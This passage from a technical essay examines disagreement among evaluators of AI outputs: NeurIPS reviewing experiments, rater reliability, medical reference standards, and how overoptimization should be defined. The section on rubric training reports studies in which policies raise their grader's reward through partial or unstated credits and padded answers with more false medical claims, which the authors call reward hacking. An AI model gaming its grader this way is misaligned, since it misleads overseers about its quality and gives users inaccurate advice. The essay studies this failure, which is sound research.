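which came to 70.8%. This is the same half-point rule for ties as in the Tülu evaluation. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, experts may therefore agree less about them.

Three experts graded each piece of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues pooled the verdicts into a win rate for each model. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, won or tied 47.6% of the time. This rate doesn't show whether the experts agreed that the model won about half the tasks or disagreed on every task.

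### Two committees for the same paper

Conference organizers can create two panels of equal standing by assigning reviewers at random. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two such panels review the same 10% or so of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. The panels judged research papers, not AI outputs, but these experiments compare whole panels making real decisions.

In 2014 the two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, according to the counts that the program chairs published in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), though the paper's text gives 25.0%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, with only 22 accepted by both.

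Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a similar result for 2021. The committees differed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, and either committee would have rejected about half of what the other accepted. Excluding the 118 withdrawn papers, which were counted as agreements, raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%.

Some of these papers were close calls. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if near misses count as agreements, such as when one committee rejected a paper and the other marked it as barely acceptable. But on 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so reading only one committee's reviews would not have revealed the disagreement.

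The committees' reasons differed even more than their decisions. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analyzed the public reviews of accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. It found that the other committee exactly restated only about one in eight of a reviewer's claims and raised about a third in some form.

The committees agreed least on which papers were the best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Equally accurate reward models show a similar pattern in best-of-n sampling.

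Seven years of citations did not show which reviewers had been right about the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations (0.05), although scores did predict citations for rejected papers. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

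Nobody has repeated the direct experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead used a statistical model of public reviews to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, a similar conference, between 2017 and 2025.

The next table adds *FinResearchBench II* (2026), in which three experts checked financial reports against criteria. The table's last column gives agreement corrected for chance. Figures marked "about" are estimated from published rates.

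| Project | Verdict | Agreement | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | About 0.37 |
| ClinConsensus | Answer meets a criterion | About 77% | About 0.54 |
| PRBench | Answer meets a criterion | Macro-F1 0.813 | 0.59 |
| FinResearchBench II | Report meets a criterion | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| GDPval | Better of two pieces of work | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | About 0.34 to 0.42, depending on ties |
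| NeurIPS 2014 | Accept or reject | 74.1% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Accept or reject | 77.0% | 0.35 |

### When a larger panel helps

Averaging helps when experts share a standard and make independent errors in applying it. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a part that all experts share, with variance $\rho$, and a part of the expert's own, with variance $1-\rho$. Two single experts then correlate at $\rho$. Averaging $k$ experts leaves the shared part alone and reduces the variance of the rest to $(1-\rho)/k$, so the averages of two separate panels correlate at

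$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If single experts correlate at 0.4, the averages of two five-person panels correlate at

$$\frac{5 \times 0.4}{1 + 4 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{2.6} \approx 0.77.$$

The correlation between two panels' scores would be 0.87 with ten experts on each panel and 0.93 with twenty. If the scores are normally distributed, two single experts disagree on the order of 37% of pairs of outputs, and two five-person panels disagree on 22%.

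Averaging ratings can also make modest agreement between raters look high. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports high reliability for the average of five expert raters, with 0.748 on the lowest-scoring dimension. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.37 on that dimension. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), the reliability of diabetes specialists' ratings of clinical accuracy was 0.087 for one rater and 0.223 for the average of three. Applying the formula to 0.087 gives almost exactly 0.223, so the higher figure is a projection, not evidence that a second panel would agree.

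AI judges can appear to agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, three clinicians had an average kappa of 0.640 with one another. A panel of three AI judges reached 0.732 with the individual clinicians and 0.821 with their majority verdict. According to the study, taking a majority removes some of the noise in individual verdicts, so these figures don't show that the AI panel has more expertise than the clinicians.

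The 2014 NeurIPS experiment allows a real test of the formula, because two panels scored the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for each reviewer's general leniency, half the variance in scores came from the paper and half from the individual reviewer's opinion. They compare the resulting correlation of 0.50 with the observed correlation between committees, which was 0.55, and call the two consistent. But 0.50 describes two single reviewers, while each committee's score was an average of at least three. For three reviewers, the formula predicts

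$$\frac{3 \times 0.50}{1 + 2 \times 0.50} = 0.75.$$

The observed correlation is about three standard errors below that. It also fits the decisions better. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.55, two committees that each accept 26% of papers would have about half their accepted papers in common, as these did.

A likely reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee were not independent. They discussed papers under the same area chair. Most papers had only one committee, so the effect of anything its members shared would look like a property of the paper.

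### Panels from different schools

Experts can also share a standard because they trained in the same place or belong to the same school of thought. Let a score be the sum of three parts: quality as everyone sees it, with variance $\sigma_q^2$; the school's own view of that output, with variance $\sigma_s^2$; and the individual's error, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If each panel comes from one school, two panels from different schools correlate at

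$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/k}.$$

A larger panel shrinks only the last term. In this invented example, the variances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so two experts from the same school again correlate at 0.4.

| Experts per panel | Panels from the same school | Panels from different schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

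If scores are normally distributed, the two schools would order a third of all pairs differently even with unlimited experts, although each school could report nearly perfect reliability. If every panel mixed experts from both schools, the panels would agree again because each would average the same two standards, but the schools would disagree as much as before.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health after an extensive calibration session. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. If these are single-rater figures and the differences are noise, the average ratings of two panels would correlate at 0.8 with 10 to 42 psychiatrists on each, depending on which correlation is used. The study concludes that the psychiatrists had different principles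 about how an AI should respond, in which case adding more psychiatrists from each school of thought would not resolve the disagreement. But it can't rule out noise, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once.

Schools can also differ by a constant amount, with one stricter about everything. This matters less for overoptimization, because subtracting the same number from every score does not move a turning point, but it does affect pass rates. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged whether AI models responded appropriately when a question lacked information, and their kappa was 0.47 on 50 items. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the responses, while four AI judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more, so how safe the models look depends partly on who judges them.

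### What medicine does without a definitive test

Researchers normally evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with a better one, called the reference standard. For many conditions, no test is good enough to serve as the reference standard, and medicine has three common substitutes.

A *composite reference standard* combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test is positive. The usual objection is that the result depends largely on the rule. If three tests each wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, and their errors are independent, an "any positive" rule flags 14% of them. Requiring all three to be positive nearly eliminates false positives but misses more real cases. NeurIPS had to choose a rule in 2021 for papers reviewed by two committees. Each committee accepted about 23% of these papers; 34% were accepted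 by at least one committee and 11% by both. The organizers accepted any paper that either committee had accepted, except for a few with serious flaws. A composite is also biased if it includes the test under evaluation, because that test's result is then partly compared with itself.

In *expert adjudication*, specialists try to agree on a diagnosis from all the available records. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used it for 300 cases from a South African hospital because no single gold standard covered such varied conditions. Two specialists reviewed each case separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and only then looked at an AI model's diagnosis. This order matters because seeing the AI's answer first may bias experts toward it.

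The main objection to adjudication is that it records a consensus without showing how firm it was. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools for emergency triage, two clinicians gave identical scores on a six-point scale only 48.7% of the time before adjudication, although 88.8% of their scores were within one point. A different panel might also reach a different consensus. Bassett and colleagues had separate panels re-score 30 AI diagnoses, and the rank correlation with the original panels' scores was 0.40 for the main diagnosis and 0.11 for the list of alternatives. These figures probably understate agreement, because the second panels saw the first panels' diagnosis and reasoning but not the patient's records. The team also asked its most senior specialists to review 20 cases in which the AI models and the panel strongly disagreed, and reports that the reviews favored the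 models. The specialists could see both diagnoses, and the cases were deliberately extreme, but the result shows that a second adjudication may overturn the first.

*Latent class analysis* treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of results across tests. With two tests, there are five unknowns: how common the condition is, and each test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The results provide only three independent numbers, so there is no unique solution. With three tests, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which are just enough to estimate them.

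The standard version assumes that the tests make independent errors given the patient's true condition. If two tests share a flaw, the analysis will count their shared errors as evidence about the condition. Similarly, if two of three expert graders belonged to the same school of thought, their agreement would make them look accurate and the third look unreliable, even if all three applied their own standards perfectly.

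## Training runs on which reference evaluators disagree

Two evaluators can disagree about many single outputs and still agree that training improved a policy. Suppose judge A prefers the trained policy's response on a share $a$ of prompts, and judge B reverses A's verdict on a randomly chosen share $e$ of them. B then prefers the trained policy on a share

$$b = \tfrac12 + (a-\tfrac12)(1-2e).$$

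If judge A prefers the trained policy on 60% of prompts and judge B reverses a random quarter of A's verdicts, B still prefers it on 55%. Random disagreement makes a gain look smaller, but can't turn it into a loss unless the judges disagree on more than half the prompts. A reversal normally requires systematic disagreement, which training can produce. If one judge likes detail, the other likes brevity, and training lengthens nearly every response, the first judge will favor the trained policy in most of their disagreements.

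### Size, sign and turning point

Two reference evaluators may agree that a policy improved but disagree on how much. They may also disagree on whether it improved, with one scoring the trained policy above the starting policy and the other scoring it below. Or they may disagree on the turning point, where scores stop rising and start falling. Between their two turning points, one evaluator's scores fall while the other's still rise.

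A single difference in taste can cause all of these disagreements. In a hypothetical run, let $t$ be the number of training steps in hundreds. Quality apart from length has changed by $4t - t^2$ since the start, and responses grow steadily longer. A reader who gives length a weight of $w$ scores the total change as $4t - t^2 + wt$, which peaks at $t = (4+w)/2$.

| Reader's attitude to length | w | Turning point | Change by step 200 |
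|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 1 | Step 250 | +6 |
| Indifferent | 0 | Step 200 | +4 |
| Mildly dislikes it | −1 | Step 150 | +2 |
| Strongly dislikes it | −3 | Step 50 | −2 |

A conflict between the proxy and a reference evaluator is ordinary overoptimization, not a disagreement between reference evaluators. In their work on reward shaping, Wang and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model more and more strongly toward responses that a reward model scored highly. The reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered responses as good as or better than the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Because the responses were steered toward high reward-model scores, those scores are not evidence against GPT-4's ratings.

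### Training on rubrics with a weak or a strong grader

The most detailed evidence of a disagreement between reference evaluators comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who studied training on rubrics. Each prompt has a list of weighted criteria, a grader model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, on medical or science prompts and with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

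A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' responses on the same criteria. On medical responses from the starting policy, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B matched it 92.1% of the time. On science responses the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%, and most of GPT-4o-mini's errors there were overly generous grades.

The *exploitation rate* measures how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the grader's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the team found the criteria that the training grader now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

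$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if its credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. The sums run over all criteria of all prompts.

Suppose the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and a panel of three models rejects four unanimously and two more by 2–1. The exploitation rate is 40%, although a majority of the panel rejects 60%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call the rate a lower bound on the share of incorrect credits. It is certainly a lower bound on the share that a majority of this panel would reject, but three models can make the same mistake, so human experts might reject fewer than four. The team compared unanimous rejections with experts' labels on about 3,000 criteria in each field. The macro-F1 was about 0.80, which leaves room for both mistaken and missed rejections.

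With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate may mean that the policy is finding more ways to fool the grader, or that it is running out of criteria it can actually meet. A criterion that loses its credit and later regains it also counts as new. So the number of wrong credits is useful alongside the rate. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), assumed it had made a point it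 never stated (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%).

### A small disagreement about when to stop

For the medical policies, the team added a second reference evaluator. GPT-4.1 graded responses to 1,000 HealthBench prompts, whose criteria played no part in training. These are the scores for the policy trained with the weak grader:

| Training step | Panel, using the training criteria | HealthBench |
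|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2457 | 0.2143 |
| 100 | 0.3316 | 0.2545 |
| 200 | 0.3647 | **0.2925** |
| 250 | 0.3789 | 0.2907 |
| 300 | 0.3693 | 0.2820 |
| 350 | **0.3792** | 0.2847 |
| 450 | 0.3597 | 0.2773 |

By both measures, the policy improved overall but declined late in training. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, while the panel's scores were highest at steps 250 and 350, which were nearly tied. After the peak, the policy lost 19% of its HealthBench gain (the paper's text gives 25%) and 15% of its gain with the panel. GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show this decline and were still at or near their highest at the end. With the strong grader, HealthBench scores rose to 0.319 by step 350 and barely changed afterward.

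Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a judge. They have the policy write responses with the criteria in view, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write those responses without seeing the criteria. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four runs, changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

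### The same judges with and without the rubric

The team had the three panel models compare the final medical policy trained with the strong grader to the starting policy on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, the panel had a majority winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those prompts (70%).

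When judging without the rubric, the models also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The table gives the averages and the changes when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
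| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

In all four runs, each of the three judges gave the trained policy a lower overall score. The medical policy trained with the weak grader had the largest drop, 2.26 points, even though its HealthBench score and its score from the panel with the rubric had both improved.

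The same models produced both verdicts, so the conflict comes from their instructions. A reference evaluator is therefore a model together with its instructions, and changing the instructions can change the verdict on a whole training run.

### Which verdict should count

Mahmoud and colleagues call the result reward hacking because the policy raised its reward while moving away from response quality. They are treating the rubric-free verdict as the measure of quality. The best argument for doing so is that the verdict with the rubric is not an independent check. For that verdict, the judges used the same criteria the policy had trained on, so they would overlook anything those criteria left out.

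About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as an error. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. Its responses nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims. False medical claims are a defect by almost any standard, so their increase is a good reason to give the rubric-free verdict more weight.

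But the rubric-free judges had detailed instructions too. Their prompt made conciseness and relevance separate dimensions and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. It also told them to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Listing many items and getting several wrong is the trained policy's main weakness. So the experiment compares a rubric written for each prompt with general instructions that penalize long, error-prone answers.

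Conciseness dropped the most, and length is also the most common cause of disagreement among human annotators. Responses that met more criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.18), but not a larger share of incorrect claims (−0.03). Someone who wants a thorough answer and can check it might accept more errors in exchange for thoroughness, but someone who will act on every claim probably shouldn't.

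The human evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Experts checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, which supports using the panel with a rubric, but nobody checked whether experts comparing whole answers would share the panel's preferences when it judges without one.

HealthBench offers a partial test, because its criteria weren't used in training and 22.5% of their weight is on things a response should avoid. On HealthBench prompts that had a majority winner both with and without the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy 68% of the time with the rubric and the starting policy 57% of the time without it. The conflict is much smaller but still present, so reusing the training criteria is probably not its only cause. Physicians disagree on more than a fifth of HealthBench verdicts, so this rubric is not a definitive standard.

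For medical advice, the loss of accuracy seems a good enough reason to lean toward the rubric-free verdict. If the two verdicts do have equal standing, a developer could report that the policy became more complete, more long-winded and less accurate, but not that it became better or worse overall. Adding more judges with either set of instructions would probably just confirm the verdict those instructions already produce. The self-internalization gap wouldn't help, because it follows the rubric-based scores. With the strong grader, it kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, which the rubric-free judges judged worse than the starting policy.

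### Runs on which reference evaluators agree

Evaluators agree on some runs, including some that were overoptimized. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to the harder HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In a similar run on science rubrics, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

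Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in Claude could not explain the fall, but they acknowledge that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could still change the shape of the curve. For example, a judge that dislikes length would penalize responses more as they got longer. So they also examined the responses and found that, late in the science run, every response reached the length limit and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Few reference evaluators would rate that as an improvement. The medical decline also fits the earlier HealthBench result, in which GPT-4.1 was the judge, although the two teams started from different Qwen models.

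In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), human and AI judges agreed that a training run had succeeded. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on a mixture of rubric scores, overall ratings and automatic checks. Four AI judges and three non-expert people then compared its responses with the starting policy's on the same 150 prompts, without knowing which policy had written which response.

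| Judges | Preferred trained policy | Tie | Preferred starting policy | Trained policy's share, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models | 57–62% | 23–27% | 15–17% | 77–81% |
| Three people | 45–55% | 34–47% | 8–11% | 83–85% |

All seven judges preferred the trained policy, and their apparent disagreement about the size of the improvement depends largely on how ties are counted. People gave the trained policy a lower win rate than the AI judges did, but they also declared more ties, and when they chose a winner, they picked the trained policy slightly more often. A person's tie meant that neither response was clearly better. Each AI judge saw every pair in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

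### Benchmarks that rank policies differently

Weng and colleagues also tested Rubicon-Preview, a policy that another team had trained from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using rubrics. It scored 8.6 points higher than the Qwen model on Arena-Hard and 3 to 5 points higher on two writing benchmarks, all of which use an AI judge. It scored 2.7 and 2.2 points lower on two tests of following explicit instructions. The changes differ in sign, but the benchmarks measure different abilities on different prompts. Two evaluators could accept all five results and disagree only about how much each ability matters.

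A reversal can also occur within one benchmark. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, introduced a training method that saves on preference labels by requesting them only for prompts on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. They compared it with two earlier methods, SEA and COPO, on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with standard errors over three training seeds:

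| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 8.06% | 9.23% |
| COPO | 11.09% ± 0.46 | **11.89%** ± 0.52 |
| SEA | 11.54% ± 0.50 | 11.03% ± 0.57 |
| AERO | **11.71%** ± 0.43 | 11.01% ± 0.49 |

AERO has the highest length-controlled win rate and the lowest raw win rate of the three methods. COPO leads only on raw win rate, possibly because its responses were about 9% longer than AERO's. The reward model also ranked AERO first, but it isn't independent of the training because it supplied the labels. Singhal and colleagues consider the length-controlled rate fairer, though they don't claim a clear winner for this model. All three methods improved on the starting policy by either win rate, so the disagreement is only about which method is best.

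### Telling a real split from noise

AERO leads COPO by 0.62 points on the length-controlled measure and trails it by 0.88 points on the raw one. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.63 and 0.71, so chance could easily have produced the reversal.

A convincing comparison needs the same prompts, and preferably the same responses, for every reference evaluator. The reversal with and without the rubric meets this condition, but the different turning points for the medical policy do not. The panel graded responses to 300 of the study's own test prompts and HealthBench has a separate set, so the difference in prompts might explain the later peak.

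Each evaluator's change between two checkpoints also needs an interval. Let $d_{ij}$ be evaluator $j$'s score for the later checkpoint on prompt $i$ minus its score for the earlier one. With $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the average change is

$$\bar d_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the changes. Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt prevents differences in difficulty between prompts from inflating the interval. There is good evidence of a split in sign only if one evaluator's interval lies entirely above zero and the other's lies entirely below. Changes of +3 and +1 may differ significantly, but that is a disagreement about size. If one interval includes zero, that evaluator may have seen no change at all.

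Between steps 200 and 350 of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose by 0.0145 and the HealthBench score fell by 0.0078. The confidence intervals for these two changes would both exclude zero only if the changes on individual prompts had a standard deviation below about 0.13 for each score. The paper doesn't give these standard deviations, so the apparent disagreement about when to stop training could be noise.

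Choosing the checkpoints after looking at the curves makes the problem worse. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, so the score tends to fall afterward even if the policy hasn't changed. Experimenters can avoid this by using half the prompts to find each evaluator's peak and the other half to test whether the scores move in opposite directions between the peaks.

Intervals over prompts describe only the policy from one run. A claim about a training method also requires several runs with different random seeds. With three seeds per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to reach the usual 95% threshold. That is roughly 1.7 points for AERO's length-controlled lead and 2.0 points for its raw deficit. If the observed differences are accurate, confirming both would take around a dozen seeds per method.

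Mahmoud and colleagues used one seed per configuration, and their intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Still, the rubric-free judges preferred the starting policy in all four runs, which would happen only one time in 16 if each preference were a coin flip. The margin on the medical prompts is also far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The reversal is probably real, though another seed might change its size.

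## Defining overoptimization against several references

Suppose two reference evaluators, A and B, have equal standing and disagree for reasons other than noise or different prompts. Both score the same best-of-n responses as n increases. Each evaluator's scores follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. In this invented example, A has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and B has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.15$.

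| d | n (approximate) | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | **1.00** | 1.20 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | **1.35** |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.20 |

A's turning point is $d = 2$ and B's is $d = 3$. Moving from 2 to 3 lowers A's score by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.15. The two amounts are not comparable, because each evaluator has its own scale. Doubling all of B's scores would raise the gain to 0.30 but leave B's ranking of the policies unchanged. The curves do show where each evaluator's score rises and falls.

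When two rewards have an equal claim to be the true one, the usual definition of overoptimization, which Aouad and colleagues also use, does not determine whether the policy at $d = 2.5$ is overoptimized. The answer depends on the kind of disagreement between A and B.

### One evaluator is mistaken

Perhaps the policy either improved between $d = 2$ and $d = 3$ or it didn't, and one evaluator is wrong. Philosophers discuss this situation as *peer disagreement*. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, counts a friend as your peer on a question if you think you would each be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Equal standing is much the same relation between two evaluators, as judged by a laboratory that has to rely on both.

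In Elga's main example, two friends watch a horse race and become equally confident that different horses won. Elga argues for the *equal weight view*, that each should think the other just as likely to be right. Suppose instead that you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 independent disagreements, you could be more than 99.9% sure that you had been right more often than your friend, without ever learning who won. Your only evidence that you were the better judge would be that your friend's verdicts differed from yours. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it adopted A as the gold standard, counted every disagreement as an error by B, and then cited B's error rate as a reason to trust A.

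The equal weight view lets you take the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If you know that your friend reasons badly in hot weather, and the day is hot, you should trust yourself more. You should also trust yourself more if your friend's answer is absurd, such as $280 for one person's share of a modest dinner when you calculated $28. The weight you give each answer should depend on how likely you would have thought each of you to be right in circumstances like these, before you worked through the question. Similarly, a laboratory that knows B tends to overlook repetition might trust A and B equally in general, but trust A more when they disagree about very long responses. Two evaluators could therefore deserve equal trust at the start of a run but not later, because optimization changes the responses they judge.

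Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion about questions that take judgment. In his example, two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and models, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks each should move toward the other's estimate, and that their disagreement is an opportunity to become more accurate.

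Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects the appeal to symmetry. One of two equally good judges may do better on a particular occasion, just as two chess players of equal skill don't always draw. Whoever assessed the evidence correctly can reasonably keep their view, and calling the two positions symmetrical anyway assumes that the quality of the assessment doesn't count. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that the rational response depends on all the evidence, and objects that under the equal weight view only the distribution of opinions matters.

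Kelly's argument gives a laboratory a reason to go back to the responses. If B's score rose because B missed false medical claims, someone can check the claims. But a laboratory that has only the two curves can't tell which evaluator judged better. As Elga points out, comparing verdicts gives you no evidence that you are the better judge, even if you are. Given only the curves, the equal weight view assigns a 50% chance that the policy at $d = 2.5$ is past its peak quality.

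All of this assumes that there is a fact to be wrong about. Kelly separates doubt about what the fact is from doubt about whether there is one, and sets aside the second kind. One of his examples is whether a desire to intimidate the Soviet Union played a role in Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb. Historians disagree, but presumably there is a fact about whether it did. Whether a 356-word answer about necklaces is better than a 53-word one seems to be a different sort of question. If A's scores fall only because A dislikes long answers, neither evaluator has necessarily made a mistake.

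### Each verdict holds relative to its evaluator

"Overoptimized" may be an incomplete description, like "to the left", which makes sense only relative to something. There is then no conflict in saying that at $d = 2.5$ the policy is overoptimized relative to A but not relative to B.

This is the most cautious reading, since it goes no further than the measurements. Nobody has to decide which evaluator is better. The reading also suits a developer whose evaluators represent different groups of users and who could give one group the policy at $d = 2$ and the other the policy at $d = 3$.

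Christensen's objection to a "live and let live" attitude applies here. Two doctors examine the same patient and discuss the case thoroughly. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65% chance of being true, and the second gives it 35%. If the simpler theory is true, the right treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while granting that the colleague's opinion has just as much rational support. The first doctor should either conclude that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move toward the colleague's view.

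A developer with one policy to release is in a similar position. "Overoptimized by A but not by B" is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether to stop at 2 or at 3. The comparison with the doctors is imperfect because their patient has one illness or the other. Christensen asks whether the colleague's way of weighing evidence leads to equally accurate beliefs, but when the difference is one of taste, there may be no fact for a belief to match. The objection therefore seems to count against acting on a relative verdict as if it were the whole truth, not against the verdict itself.

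### There is no fact where acceptable standards conflict

"Better" may also be vague, as "bald" is, with A and B as two acceptable ways of making it precise. The best-known theory that treats vagueness this way is *supervaluationism*, which Fine (1975) set out in detail in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

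Suppose the standards of A and B are the only admissible ones. Then it is true that the policy at $d = 1.5$ is better than the starting policy and that the policy at $d = 3.5$ is past its best. But "the policy at $d = 2.5$ is past its best" is neither true nor false, and more labeling by A or B will not change that.

Fine's main argument concerns the logical relations between borderline statements. Suppose a blob of color is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words precise puts one shade in both categories. Both statements join two indefinite halves, so the status of the parts doesn't determine the status of the whole. Supervaluationism gives the right result by checking the whole statement against each way of making the words precise.

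The same method gives sensible results for the two curves. "The best stopping point is somewhere from 2 to 3" is true by both standards, although no single value is the best stopping point by both. "The policy at $d = 2.5$ either is or isn't past its best" is also true by both, even though neither half of the statement is. A developer can therefore reason normally without choosing between A and B.

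Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* show how the supervaluationist reading differs from the relative one. A professor who spells the word "judgment" need not retract anything on learning that "judgement" is also correct, but someone who calls a ferry seaworthy should withdraw the claim on learning that the ferry is a borderline case. On the relative reading, B's curve is like the second spelling, so "overoptimized by A" stands. On the supervaluationist reading, the policy at $d = 2.5$ is a borderline case, like the ferry, so a developer who called it overoptimized based on A's scores has to withdraw the claim on learning that B is equally acceptable.

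Critics doubt that a statement is true just because it is true on every precise reading. The encyclopedia cites Michael Tye's objection that if nobody has settled what a statement means, we can say at most that it would have been true if someone had. Fine also departed from supervaluationism, proposing a different approach in *The possibility of vagueness* (2017).

A laboratory has the more practical problem of deciding which standards are admissible. Fine accepts that most vague words have borderline cases of borderline cases. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a third evaluator belongs in the reference set, which would make it unclear which policies are in dispute. Fine's theory also deals with deficient meaning, not ignorance. If B gives high scores to computer code that doesn't run, B has made a mistake, and defining "better" more precisely won't fix it.

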